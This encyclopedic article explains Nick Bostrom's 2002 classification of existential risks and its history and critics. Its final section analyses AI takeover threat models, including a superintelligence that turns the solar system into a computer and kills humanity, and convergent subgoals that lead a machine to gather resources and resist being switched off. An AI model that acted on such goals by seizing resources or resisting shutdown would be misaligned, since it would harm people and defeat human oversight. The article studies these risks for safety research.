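# Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers: Nick Bostrom's 2002 classification of existential risks

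## Where the 2002 classification came from and what it classified

An existential risk is a threat that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or leave it alive with most of its future permanently lost. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, then a lecturer at Yale University, gave the term this meaning in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which sorted such threats into four categories: bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Only the bangs are sudden extinctions. In the other three, somebody survives, at least for a long while, and the disaster is what the survivors can never have or what they slowly lose.

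Bostrom named nineteen scenarios across the categories and added "something unforeseen" to each category. The scenarios range from asteroid impact and nuclear war to the shutdown of a computer simulation that we might be living in without knowing it. Several involve a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human level, which he usually imagined as a machine.

### Before the paper

Other writers had already surveyed the ways humanity might end, including the philosopher John Leslie in his book *The End of the World* (1996). He began with war, pollution and disease, went on to less familiar dangers, and asked why anyone should want to prolong human history. He also gave two chapters to the doomsday argument, which treats our early place in human history as evidence that it will be short.

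The subject reached a wider audience in April 2000, when *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy feared that genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) might together leave humanity with no future. In a reply that July, Karin (2000), who directed the American supercomputing partnership NPACI, wrote that the article was "getting a lot of buzz" and that Joy had repeated his worries at Aspen Institute forums and on CNN.

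Bostrom drew on both Leslie, who commented on the paper, and Joy, whom he credited for discussions. He was still surprised by how little systematic work existed. He thought this was partly because the gravest risks came from technologies people had only recently begun to understand, and partly because the topic is speculative, crosses many disciplines and is depressing to think about.

Bostrom came to the subject through transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to radically improve human biology and lifespans. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, describes him as a student of philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence who spent his spare time corresponding with other transhumanists and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Three of the classification's four categories reflect this background, because they compare an outcome with the kind of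 future transhumanists wanted.

### From a talk to a journal article

The paper started as a talk in Palo Alto, California, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned with nanotechnology, on 20–22 April 2001. The title, as it stands in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015), continued: "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong". (The Future of Humanity Institute was the Oxford research centre that Bostrom founded in 2005; it closed in April 2024.)

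The subject would have been familiar to the audience. The programme (Foresight Institute, 2001) lists a talk by the institute's chairman, Eric Drexler, on nanotechnology and its expected effects, and evening special interest groups on the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which technological change, driven by machine intelligence, outruns human understanding. The topics list for the previous year's meeting, the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), included a session on the risks of "run-away AI". Participants were to assume that a machine with human-level intelligence was possible and likely within five to thirty years, and that it could redesign itself and change its own primary goals.

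Bostrom had a written draft three weeks after the talk. He announced it in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2001), a message to a mailing list dated 12 May, and told anyone going to the Transvision conference in Berlin that he would present the paper again there. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, on the Foresight website, he described the draft as a "beefed-up version" of his presentation, asked for comments, and wondered whether it might become a white paper for the institute.

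It became a journal article instead, published on 1 March 2002 in volume 9 of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. According to the *Journal History* of what is now the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, Bostrom and David Pearce founded the journal in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, to publish subjects that mainstream journals "shun as too speculative, radical, or interdisciplinary". In the editorial *Celebrating our past, imagining our future*, an editor who took over in 2008 listed Bostrom as one of four predecessors. The classification's first readers therefore largely shared his interests, though the article did go through peer review, and Bostrom thanked several anonymous referees.

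In the paper, Bostrom recommended more spending on counter-terrorism, civil defence and the monitoring of epidemics, and added a note saying that he had written the passage before the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to his CV, he was at Yale until 2002 and at Oxford from 2003, which is why the edition on his website has an Oxford address and the journal version has a Yale one.

### Six kinds of risk

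Bostrom began by describing the seriousness of a risk along three dimensions. Scope is the size of the group at risk, intensity is how badly each member would fare, and probability is the best current estimate of how likely the bad outcome is. He set probability aside for the moment and crossed scope with intensity to make a grid of six cells. He put an example in five of them and an X in the last.

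| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Your car is stolen | Death |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X (existential risk) |

(On his website Bostrom has since replaced "death" with "fatal car crash", which makes a neater pair with the stolen car.)

People can recover from an endurable harm, or at least find ways of coping with it. A terminal harm either kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they have radically less chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. Besides death, Bostrom counted permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence as terminal for a person, and permanent enslavement as terminal for a people. Since the personal row includes harms that the victim survives, the global row has to include futures in which humanity survives but is irreversibly crippled.

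Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where the disaster "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second possibility was his addition to his predecessors' work. Leslie's subject was extinction, and Joy, in Karin's summary, worried about whether humanity would have any future at all. Bostrom put human extinction under the same heading as survival under an unshakeable tyranny or a permanent return to primitive conditions. The paper's subtitle, *Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios and Related Hazards*, slightly understates the importance of the scenarios in which humanity survives.

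The classification groups such different outcomes together because they are all permanent. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by suffering them repeatedly and adjusting. Bostrom argued that this is impossible with a disaster that permanently fixes the course of civilization, whether it kills everyone or leaves survivors unable to change that course. The second half of the definition, which covers outcomes short of extinction, is much harder to apply than the first. Judging that a species' potential has been "drastically" curtailed requires some view of what that potential was, whereas an observer can recognize extinction without any theory of the good life. Bostrom gave no threshold for "drastically."

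Bostrom relied mostly on duration to classify hard cases. A world war fought with conventional weapons, a worldwide dark age that eventually passes, and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years are all global in scope, and he called the war and the Reich "extremely horrible". He classed all three as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. If the Reich could make itself permanent, it would move to the terminal column.

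An event's cell also depends on scope, so the same event can belong in different cells for different groups. Bostrom did not count a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as an existential risk, since it would not permanently thwart humankind's potential, though it might well be terminal for the cities under attack. The ten-year Reich could likewise be terminal for the peoples it persecuted. He added that "endurable" does not mean acceptable.

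The definition covers threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which need not be biologically human. The abstract of the May 2001 draft referred to the potential of "human civilization", while the published abstract refers to the potential of this wider class. Bostrom did not always keep to the wider wording, and the sentence after the definition refers to "humankind as a whole". The difference doesn't matter for an asteroid impact, but it does if intelligent machines outlive us.

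### Why an impossible disaster was still a risk

Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might start a runaway chain reaction and "ignite" the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still called the test the first man-made existential risk.

Bostrom meant probability subjectively, as the credence that the available evidence supports at a given time. If the people who have to decide cannot rule out a disaster, going ahead is a gamble for them, even if later physics shows that the chance was always zero. He used the subjective sense because we have nothing else to base our decisions on. He regarded this reasoning as the sound core of the precautionary principle, and thought that stronger versions of the principle, such as those about who bears the burden of proof, easily become simplistic.

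An existential risk can therefore disappear without any change in the world, because somebody does a better calculation. Bostrom also did not need to show that a disaster would happen, or even that it could. When he asked whether an all-out nuclear war would really exterminate humankind, he first replied that it is enough that we cannot be sure it wouldn't. He treated particle accelerators the same way. Our best theories seem to rule out an experiment that destroys the planet, but physicists run experiments because they don't know what will happen.

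The estimate has to be the best one that current knowledge allows, so one person's fear doesn't create a risk. Bostrom also left supernovae, solar flares, supervolcanoes and various religious doomsdays off his list of bangs because they seemed too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. In practice, then, a threat had to be more than merely possible to be listed, although he did not say how likely it had to be.

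Such estimates are also hard to check from outside. Betting markets could supply the best current estimate for many other questions, but not for this one. "Only a fool would bet on human extinction", Bostrom wrote, since nobody would be around to pay up. That leaves the judgement of well-informed people, which was sometimes alarming in the case of the Cold War's nuclear arsenals. Bostrom considered these a much greater existential risk than the first atomic test, and he cited a report that President Kennedy once put the probability of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union "somewhere between one out of three and even".

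The nuclear cases also explain why Bostrom considered existential risk new. He thought that, apart from a species-destroying comet or asteroid, there had probably been no significant existential risk in human history before the mid-twentieth century, and certainly none that anyone could have acted on.

### Posthumanity, and four borrowed names

The definitions of crunches, shrieks and whimpers all depend on the term "posthumanity". Bostrom explained in a note that it means a society of technologically enhanced beings that "we might one day be able to become", with much greater intellectual and physical capacities than ours and much longer lives. He cited the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which he had written with others in 1999.

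The "we" in that phrase shows that "posthuman" refers to our own possible future, or our descendants', and not to a time after humans have gone. Bostrom counted failure to reach that future as a catastrophe, a standard that later critics disputed. He did not say how much more intelligent or longer-lived people would have to become before the word applied.

The names of the categories have two sources, and Bostrom gave both. One is the end of T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men":

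> This is the way the world ends
> Not with a bang but a whimper

The other is the title of a book by the philosopher John Earman, *Bangs, Crunches, Whimpers and Shrieks* (1995), which is about general relativity, not human extinction. It deals in particular with singularities, where the theory's account of spacetime breaks down, and "acausal" spacetimes, which raise questions such as whether time travel is physically possible. Oppy called the book outstanding in a review, and warned that even readers with a fair background in the mathematics might struggle with parts of it.

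Eliot could have supplied the bang and the whimper, but the crunch and the shriek must come from Earman. Bostrom used the words without their meanings in physics, so the names describe the categories only loosely and readers have to rely on the definitions. The title of his talk put whimpers second and crunches last. The paper swaps them, so its list runs from a humanity that dies early to one that reaches posthumanity and then gradually loses it.

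## How the four categories sort a scenario

Bostrom defined each category in one sentence and clarified the definitions with examples. In a bang, Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster, either accidental or deliberate. In a crunch, human life continues in some form, but humankind permanently loses its potential to become posthuman. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arises, but it covers only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises but changes, gradually but irrevocably, until the things we value have vanished or survive only to a minuscule degree.

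He gave no procedure for applying these definitions, but a reader can turn them into four questions. The order is a reconstruction, and it puts nearly all of his examples where he put them:

1. Does intelligent life from Earth survive? If a relatively sudden disaster ends it, the scenario is a bang.
2. If it survives, does it ever reach posthumanity? If it never does, the scenario is a crunch.
3. If it reaches posthumanity, is the result narrow from the start? If so, the scenario is a shriek.
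4. If the start is good, does the civilization later decay, gradually and for good? If so, the scenario is a whimper.

A scenario that fits none of the four categories is not an existential disaster, even if civilization ends. The part of the universe we could colonize appears to be finite, so even the most successful civilization would eventually run out of usable energy. Bostrom thought this might be the best ending we can hope for, and he did not call it a whimper because humanity could by then have realized a good part of its potential.

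A scenario is a crunch only if humanity never reaches posthumanity, so people living in a stagnant society could not tell from their surroundings whether they were in one. Even a thousand years of stagnation might still end in recovery, and calling their situation a crunch would be a forecast that it won't.

### The 23 entries

Bostrom listed 23 entries under the four definitions, counting the four catch-alls. The entries within each category are in his order, which roughly follows how probable he thought each one was. The last column marks the entries that involve AI or uploads (human minds transferred to a computer).

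| Category | Entry | AI or uploads? |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | No |
| Bang | Nuclear holocaust | No |
| Bang | We live in a simulation and it gets shut down | No |
| Bang | Badly programmed superintelligence | Yes |
| Bang | Genetically engineered biological agent | No |
| Bang | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology ("gray goo") | No |
| Bang | Something unforeseen | Open |
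| Bang | Physics disasters | No |
| Bang | Naturally occurring disease | No |
| Bang | Asteroid or comet impact | No |
| Bang | Runaway global warming | No |
| Crunch | Resource depletion or ecological destruction | No |
| Crunch | Misguided world government or other static social order | No |
| Crunch | "Dysgenic" pressures | No |
| Crunch | Technological arrest | No |
| Crunch | Something unforeseen | Open |
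| Shriek | Takeover by a transcending upload | Yes |
| Shriek | Flawed superintelligence | Yes |
| Shriek | Repressive totalitarian global regime | In one version |
| Shriek | Something unforeseen | Open |
| Whimper | Evolution erodes our potential or core values | Yes |
| Whimper | Killed by an extraterrestrial civilization | No |
| Whimper | Something unforeseen | Open |

The nanotechnology entries among the bangs concern bacteria-sized robots that copy themselves, feed on dirt or living matter, and could eat up the biosphere. The simulation entry rests on Bostrom's argument that future civilizations might run so many detailed simulations of their ancestors that most minds like ours would be simulated. If we are in a simulation, whoever runs it could switch it off. The physics disasters include an accelerator experiment that tips the vacuum of space into a lower-energy state, creating a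 bubble of destruction that spreads outwards at the speed of light.

The definition of a bang covers accidents as well as deliberate destruction, and Bostrom listed a nanotechnology risk of each kind. He ranked the accident lower because engineers could guard against it, for instance by making nanobots depend on a rare chemical that doesn't exist in the wild. He also admitted that the distinction isn't always clear. States in an arms race may accept a high risk of accident, and some may make their weapons risky on purpose, as a threat.

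Bostrom used one entry for engineered germs, covering both deliberate misuse and accidents, and his main example was an accident. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. The entries are mostly causes, described at varying levels of detail, whereas the four categories are outcomes, and a single cause can have several outcomes.

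### Crunches

A crunch scenario needs a reason why humanity stops short of posthumanity and a reason why it never resumes progress. Bostrom proposed four causes of crunches, but he thought crunches much less probable than bangs and advised readers not to let them dominate their thinking unless technological and economic progress slowed substantially.

Resource depletion could prevent a fallen civilization from recovering. In Bostrom's scenario, some other cataclysm destroys our technology. When the survivors try to rebuild, they face worse conditions than our ancestors did, because we have already taken the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. If they live on without ever regaining our level of technology, the outcome is a crunch. Bostrom noted, however, that surviving records of our technology could make rebuilding easier.

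In 2002 Bostrom wrote only that recovery from a collapse was "not completely certain". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he conceded that one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a global thermonuclear war, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why they wouldn't. The reasons he suggested include the loss of a critical resource, an irreversible decline of the gene pool, and a discovery that lets tiny groups bring civilization down and that nobody can erase. Resource depletion alone seems a fairly weak explanation, because it would have to prevent every later attempt to rebuild.

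A static social order could stop progress without any collapse. Bostrom imagined a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that dominates the world and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to make rebellion impossible. His fictional example was Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where the rulers keep their subjects contented and hold back any science that might disturb them. He did not think only a government could do this. Many regions struggle to build institutions that support growth, and in many places progress has stalled or reversed for long periods.

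Those places are imperfect evidence, because they had neighbours who could trade with them or conquer them. A stagnant world would have no neighbours, which makes the global case more worrying but also unprecedented. Bostrom also argued against permanent global stagnation in his 2013 paper. He reasoned that over longer periods a civilization is less likely to stay between bare survival and full technological maturity, since it should eventually rise above that range or fall below it. A regime would have to resist this tendency almost forever, and he suggested that surveillance and drugs acting on the brain might make that possible.

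At the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospect of superhuman machine intelligence, Bostrom addressed the idea that world government is far-fetched. According to the transcript, *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), he told the audience to ignore the last few years and take a much longer view. People had gone from hunter-gatherer tribes to city states, nation states and now regional forms of government. He added that listing misguided world government as a risk was no reason to oppose international governance.

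"Dysgenic" pressures are the most uncomfortable entry. The word, which Bostrom put in quotation marks, refers to selection that makes a population's inherited traits worse. It comes from eugenics, the movement to control human breeding. Bostrom thought an advanced society may depend on a large enough fraction of its people being intellectually talented, and that in some places people with more intellectual achievement seemed to have fewer children. If such selection continued long enough, he wrote, we might evolve into a less brainy and more fertile species.

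He then gave three reasons to discount the idea. First, IQ scores had risen dramatically over the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), though he conceded that researchers had not settled whether this reflected real gains in important abilities. Second, genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes that correlate with intelligence, health and long life. Third, natural selection in humans is so slow that other developments would almost certainly make the question irrelevant.

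The Flynn effect is the weakest of these arguments, because better schooling or nutrition can raise scores whatever is happening to the genes. The slowness of selection is a much stronger argument, and it holds even if the worry about fertility is correct. But it depends on technology continuing to advance. In a society already stuck for some other reason, selection would have enough time to take effect, which may be why the decline of the gene pool reappears in 2013 as something that could prevent recovery. In the 2006 talk, Bostrom described dysgenic pressures without mentioning intelligence, as evolutionary selection that leads in the wrong direction.

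Technological arrest is a crunch in which the transition to a posthuman world proves too difficult for us ever to complete. It involves no mistake or collapse, and Bostrom remarked in a note that one couldn't properly say our activities had caused it. He did not discuss whether it fits his definition of a crunch. A crunch thwarts humankind's *potential* to become posthuman, but if the obstacles are insuperable, it is unclear that we ever had that potential. The entry makes better sense if posthumanity is possible in principle but we are not good enough to reach it.

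In a note to the crunch catch-all, Bostrom also wondered about a badly programmed superintelligence that held humanity back indefinitely. It would have to be too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself, or else the case would be a shriek. (He wrote "whimper" when he asked how to classify it, evidently meaning "crunch".)

### Three hard cases

Bostrom lists nuclear war second among the bangs, and it belongs there if it kills everyone. But he begins his discussion of crunches by noting that humanity could survive an all-out nuclear war. If the survivors never regain their technology, the war has caused a crunch. If they do regain it, the war was a global but endurable disaster and falls outside the classification.

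An in-between case is hard to classify because the disaster is sudden but the extinction is slow: a few people survive under stone-age conditions, and their descendants die out centuries later. Bostrom apparently would have called this a bang too, since he mentioned the fragility of such survivors while defending nuclear war's place among the bangs. By 2006 he was saying that a nuclear holocaust probably would not happen with the arsenals of the day, though future arms races could produce larger arsenals.

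The category of a stable repressive regime depends on when it takes power, even if its rulers, beliefs and methods of control are the same. Suppose a movement with rigid religious convictions takes over the world and becomes impossible to overthrow. If it does this before posthumanity and forbids the technologies that lead there, the result is a crunch. If it takes over a century later, in a world of highly enhanced people, and permits only a very small part of the good that world could contain, the result is a shriek.

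Without a threshold for posthumanity, some versions of the regime are hard to classify. If the rulers extended their own lives and intelligence but denied this to everyone else, the result could count as either a narrow form of posthumanity or a human society with a few posthumans in charge. Bostrom lists the transcending upload, a single mind that enhances itself while everyone else stays roughly human, as a shriek, which suggests that one sufficiently superior being can be enough. This does not settle how to classify a ruling class that is merely long-lived and clever.

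Bostrom classed conquest by aliens as a whimper because it would be slow. In his scenario, humanity has spread between the galaxies and meets a hostile civilization with better technology, which would need a relatively long time to conquer so large a territory. The scenario fits poorly with his definition of a whimper, which describes a civilization that evolves in a bad direction, because the conquered civilization has not done so. If the aliens had found us on one planet and killed us all within a week, the attack would have been a bang.

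Bostrom allowed that the aliens might instead destroy us by accident, by triggering a vacuum collapse in their own physics experiments, the same process as in the accelerator disaster on the list of bangs. In his discussion of policy, he remarked that a collapse that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could reach us at any moment. Its arrival would be a bang if it came today but a whimper if it came after we had colonized a large region of space, even though no warning could travel faster than light and every settlement would die as abruptly as Earth would have.

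### What the definitions mix together

The hard cases fall into different categories because the definitions differ in how they combine the kind of outcome, its speed, and the stage civilization has reached.

| Category | Outcome | Speed | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Extinction | Relatively sudden | Not specified |
| Crunch | Human life continues, potential lost | Not specified | Before posthumanity |
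| Shriek | A very narrow posthuman world | Not specified | Posthumanity |
| Whimper | Nearly everything of value disappears | Gradual | After posthumanity begins |

A slow extinction before posthumanity fits none of the four categories. It is not sudden enough to be a bang, and it is not a crunch because human life does not continue. Bostrom left a gradual loss of human fertility off his list of bangs because he thought it too unlikely, without asking whether something gradual could be a bang at all. The categories also have no place for a flourishing posthuman civilization that collapses in a day and leaves a few primitive survivors who never recover.

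The definition of a bang is also too wide, because taken literally it covers the sudden end of a civilization that has already achieved almost everything it could. But Bostrom exempted the slow version of this ending when he discussed whimpers.

One cause can fall into several categories, which is not a fault in itself, because an event such as a nuclear war can end in more than one way. The difference between a bang and a crunch also has some practical use, since records and supplies can help only if people survive. Sorting by speed is harder to defend, because a civilization that aliens destroy over a million years has lost as much as one they destroy in a week, or more if it was larger. The 2013 version's definition of extinction has no condition about speed.

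### Popularizers and critics

At the 2006 summit, Bostrom said he used the four names because most people think of extinction first, and he wanted to draw attention to subtler ways of suffering an existential disaster. A few months later, the futurist Jamais Cascio offered a rival classification that did nearly the opposite. In a note that Boing Boing (2007) published, he explained that he had grown tired of hearing people predict the end of the world and wanted everyone to agree on "just how bad it would be".

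The "Apocalypse Richter Scale" runs from Class 0, regional devastation, through the ruin of civilization and the sterilization of the planet, to Class X, in which superhuman beings take the Earth apart for computer hardware. Because the scale measures only physical destruction, it avoids most of the confusion over speed and stage, but it has no class for a permanent tyranny in which everyone stays alive. It also ranks the dismantling of the Earth as the worst outcome, though on Bostrom's definitions this need not be a catastrophe if the beings who do it are our descendants and go on to live well.

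In *Classifying Extinction Risks*, written for the Lifeboat Foundation, a group that aims to prevent such disasters, Anissimov considered Bostrom's scheme among the most complete and useful available, but also "the least marketable". He argued that by defining disasters in terms of posthumanity, Bostrom had excluded everyone who was not already a transhumanist, and that the scheme would never spread far beyond that community.

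His complaint cannot apply to bangs, whose definition does not contain the word. Bostrom had a reply of sorts for the other three categories. He told the 2006 audience that he used "post-humanity" only as a label for the flourishing that human civilization might one day attain. If so, a popularizer should be able to replace the label and keep the categories.

Moore (2016), in *Bangs, whimpers, crunches and shrieks*, explained the categories for general readers. He described crunches as progress halting or reversing, which works well enough. For shrieks he took posthumanity to mean "hyper-advanced computing & information technology", which moves some scenarios into a different category. A regime that used supercomputers to suppress an entirely unenhanced population would be a crunch for Bostrom and a shriek for Moore. Moore also called whimpers the best-case existential threats and thought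 Bostrom ambivalent about whether to count them. But Bostrom took a clear position, excluding the exhaustion of the universe's resources and treating the erosion of our values by evolution as a serious concern.

Replacing "posthumanity" with "flourishing" causes a different problem, because the two words sort some scenarios differently. Many people would say that a peaceful, happy and permanently unenhanced humanity was flourishing, but Bostrom's definition makes it a crunch. Anissimov treated the objection to the word as a matter of public relations, but some of the people he was worried about may have understood it and disagreed with the idea.

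Bostrom's prediction about how far the scheme would spread was half right, in that it did spread. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres's history of the field, describes a first wave of research built on an explicitly transhumanist worldview and a second that grew out of longtermism, an ethical view concerned with how much value the far future will contain. The *Existential risk* page on the Alignment Forum, a site about making AI safe, still paraphrases the four categories. In literary criticism, *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's typology excludes genocide from existential risk by treating it as merely local.

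Use of the three categories that go beyond extinction spread much less. Bostrom observed in 2013 that most discussion of existential risk had dealt only with human extinction. Even writers who knew the 2002 paper sometimes kept a narrow focus. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, for example, cites it but covers only human extinction and the end of civilization. The vocabulary may be partly to blame, but extinction is also easier to picture and define, and it is difficult to separate that reason from Anissimov's explanation.

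His own substitute did not preserve the categories either. He proposed eight short names for dangerous technologies, four easy to explain (such as "neoviruses") and four harder, including a destructive "takeoff" by an AI or an uploaded mind. All eight are causes, and the list leaves out both a world government that halts progress and the slow erosion of values. He also described an existential risk as something that can set humanity "way back", which would include the temporary dark ages that Bostrom deliberately excluded.

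## The badly programmed superintelligence, listed as both bang and shriek

Bostrom lists a superintelligence with the wrong goals twice, fourth among the bangs as "Badly programmed superintelligence" and second among the shrieks as "Flawed superintelligence". Nuclear war appears only once, although it could end as a bang or a crunch. Both superintelligence entries involve the same human error. It is not obvious how one error could belong in both categories, because a bang ends Earth-originating intelligent life and a shriek does not.

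### From a request to the end of the solar system

In the bang version, people build the first superintelligence and make a mistake about its goals that leads it to annihilate humankind. Bostrom's example is turning a subgoal, which an agent pursues for the sake of something else, into a supergoal, which it pursues for its own sake. Someone tells the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

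The machine works as programmed and may well find the proof, but its goals are in the wrong order. People want a proof for reasons that involve people, such as curiosity, a career or some practical use. The machine has no reason to spare anyone, because its supergoal is the proof itself. If its supergoal were to help whoever asked, with the proof as a means, it would reject a plan that killed that person.

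Bostrom did not explain why solving a mathematical problem would take a whole solar system. Presumably more computing power always makes an answer more likely or faster, so any matter not yet used for computing is wasted. Converting that matter would kill people even if the machine had no hostility toward them.

Bostrom wrote that the machine could do all this "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". Elsewhere in the paper he gave some idea of how it might, suggesting that a superhuman upload could rapidly invent new technologies or perfect designs for nanotechnology. Without some way to build what it designs, the machine would still depend on people for its electricity. A reader who doubts that intelligence leads so easily to the ability to build things can accept the rest of the entry without being very worried by it.

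The story also depends on conditions that Bostrom left unstated. The machine is the first of its kind, and nobody else seems to have anything comparable. If a dozen superintelligences with different goals already existed, one that began to dismantle the planets would meet resistance. (That might not be much comfort to us, since a dozen badly programmed machines could also divide the solar system among themselves.)

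The story also assumes that the machine will keep its goal even if it is clever enough to work out that the questioner did not want to die.

Finally, nobody corrects the mistake in time. People would survive the errors of weaker machines and could learn from them, so either the fault must stay hidden until the machine is too powerful to stop, or people must see it and fail to fix it.

### The document behind the example

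For further analysis, Bostrom referred readers to *Friendly AI 0.9* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American non-profit. On 18 April, two days before the Foresight gathering where Bostrom gave his talk, Yudkowsky (2001) told a mailing list in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* that he was circulating the first version for comment. Yudkowsky had meant to write a small supplement to a longer paper, but after eight months the supplement was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper.

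The contents list in the announcement includes the heading "Subgoal stomp", Yudkowsky's name for the error in Bostrom's example. He developed the idea in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), dated 15 June. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* defined "Friendly AI" as the production of actions that benefit people and don't harm them, in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. A "failure of Friendliness" was any way this could go wrong, and the subgoal stomp was among the failures people asked him about most often.

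His example was the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Somebody asks an AI to prove it, and the AI turns the solar system into "computronium", matter rearranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and exterminates humanity in the process. The idea may predate both writers' versions. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* page tentatively credits Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, with a slightly different version.

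Yudkowsky described two ways this could happen. In the first, the AI has good supergoals and pursues the proof as a subgoal, but it lacks the knowledge or doesn't do enough computation to notice that its plan would ruin the things the proof was supposed to serve. He thought designers could guard against this fairly easily, because a simple rule that checks how many grams of matter an action will affect would be enough to prompt the AI to think harder about the consequences.

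He also thought such mistakes would become less likely as the AI became more intelligent, since a system able to convert the solar system could see that doing so was unfriendly. And if such errors were a serious problem, researchers should expect to see plenty of harmless ones in the laboratory first.

In the second case, the programmers make the proof a supergoal, perhaps the only one. Yudkowsky thought this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". The programmers would be giving the AI one of their own subgoals without the reasons behind it, including the need for someone to report the proof to.

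Bostrom's example is the second kind, since he wrote of mistakenly elevating a subgoal. So the author he recommended for further analysis regarded it as a blunder that only reckless people would commit. The two views don't directly contradict each other, because a stupid mistake can still happen, and Bostrom's ranking only implies that he thought this bang likelier than an engineered plague. But a reader who followed the reference would have come away somewhat reassured. Bostrom himself hoped that superintelligence would arrive early, because it could help with other dangers. He cited the same document again in the appendix, where a "friendly superintelligence" is one of his examples of a good world order.

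Yudkowsky was more worried about the attitude behind the blunder. Many people who wanted to control AIs proposed giving them a rule as an absolute command. He thought this made a catastrophe more likely, because it separated the command from the purposes the AI would need to understand to recognize when the command no longer applied. He wanted programmers to share their whole way of judging with the AI instead of issuing orders.

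Yudkowsky also pointed out that some subgoals are "convergent", meaning that they help with almost any supergoal. Examples are becoming more effective and making sure that something with the same goals continues to exist. This fills some of the gaps in Bostrom's entry by explaining why a machine with a harmless-sounding aim might still gather resources and resist being switched off. Yudkowsky did not consider convergent subgoals a fatal problem for Friendly AI, since a friendly machine would pursue them for friendly purposes.

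He assumed that people could not forcibly constrain a sufficiently advanced AI, so correcting it would depend on its cooperation. He suggested teaching a young AI never to hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. If the AI predicted that they would panic and rewrite it, they would probably be right to panic. He accepted that this rule could not hold for a mind far beyond ours, so it is useful only while programmers still understand friendliness better than the machine does.

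### The same fault as a shriek

The shriek entry, which begins with "again", describes a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and carries out the faulty goals people mistakenly gave it. This time Bostrom did not mention extermination or say what happens to human beings. The machine's goals must differ from the mathematical ones in the bang entry enough to leave a posthuman world, though a very poor one.

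The title of Loosemore's paper attacking such scenarios, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, suggests an example. A machine with the goal of making people happy might keep everyone permanently on a drug that makes them feel content. Everyone would survive, probably for a long time, but humanity would lose almost everything else it might have done with its future. The programmers made the same error as in the mathematical case, giving the machine only one part of what they wanted. If a small group deliberately gave the machine narrow goals, Bostrom would still call the result a shriek, but he dealt with that case separately.

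One fault can therefore lead to different categories, depending on the goal. Bostrom considered two further machine scenarios in his notes.

| What the machines do | What happens to people | Where the scenario appears |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the solar system into a computer | They die | Bang entry |
| Take over and carry out faulty goals | Not stated | Shriek entry |
| Hold humanity back indefinitely | They survive but never become posthuman | Note to the crunch catch-all |
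| Win a conventional war as robots of roughly human ability | They die | Note to the shriek catch-all, where Bostrom dismisses it |

In the third row, "whimper" seems to be a slip for "crunch". The word appears in both the journal version and the edition on Bostrom's website, so it is probably not a copying error on the website. Reading it as "crunch" is still an inference from the note's reasoning and the list the note is attached to.

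Such a machine would have to be strong enough to defeat every attempt at progress forever, yet too limited to count as posthuman itself. An automated system of surveillance and policing might qualify. It is harder to see how a full superintelligence could, which may be why Bostrom called the classification questionable.

In the fourth row, Bostrom considered it extremely unlikely that robots of roughly human ability would exterminate us in a conventional war. He described this as a common hypothesis in the mass media and cited *March of the Machines* (1997), by the British engineer Kevin Warwick, as defending it. He gave no argument in the note, but one follows from the condition he stated in the bang entry. Robots that are only our equals have no enormous intellectual advantage, so they would have to win by numbers or luck against humans, who already own the factories.

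Bostrom also warned elsewhere in the paper that people overrate dangers that make good stories, such as ones about heroes fighting off robot warriors. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction in his glossary between an unfriendly AI near the human level, which starts shooting people, and one far above it, which takes us apart for our atoms.

### Does the machine count as surviving life?

A bang requires the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life. The machine in the bang entry is intelligent, and people built it on Earth. If it counts as life, then Earth-originating intelligent life has not gone extinct but has spread through the solar system and become more intelligent. Bostrom did not discuss this problem.

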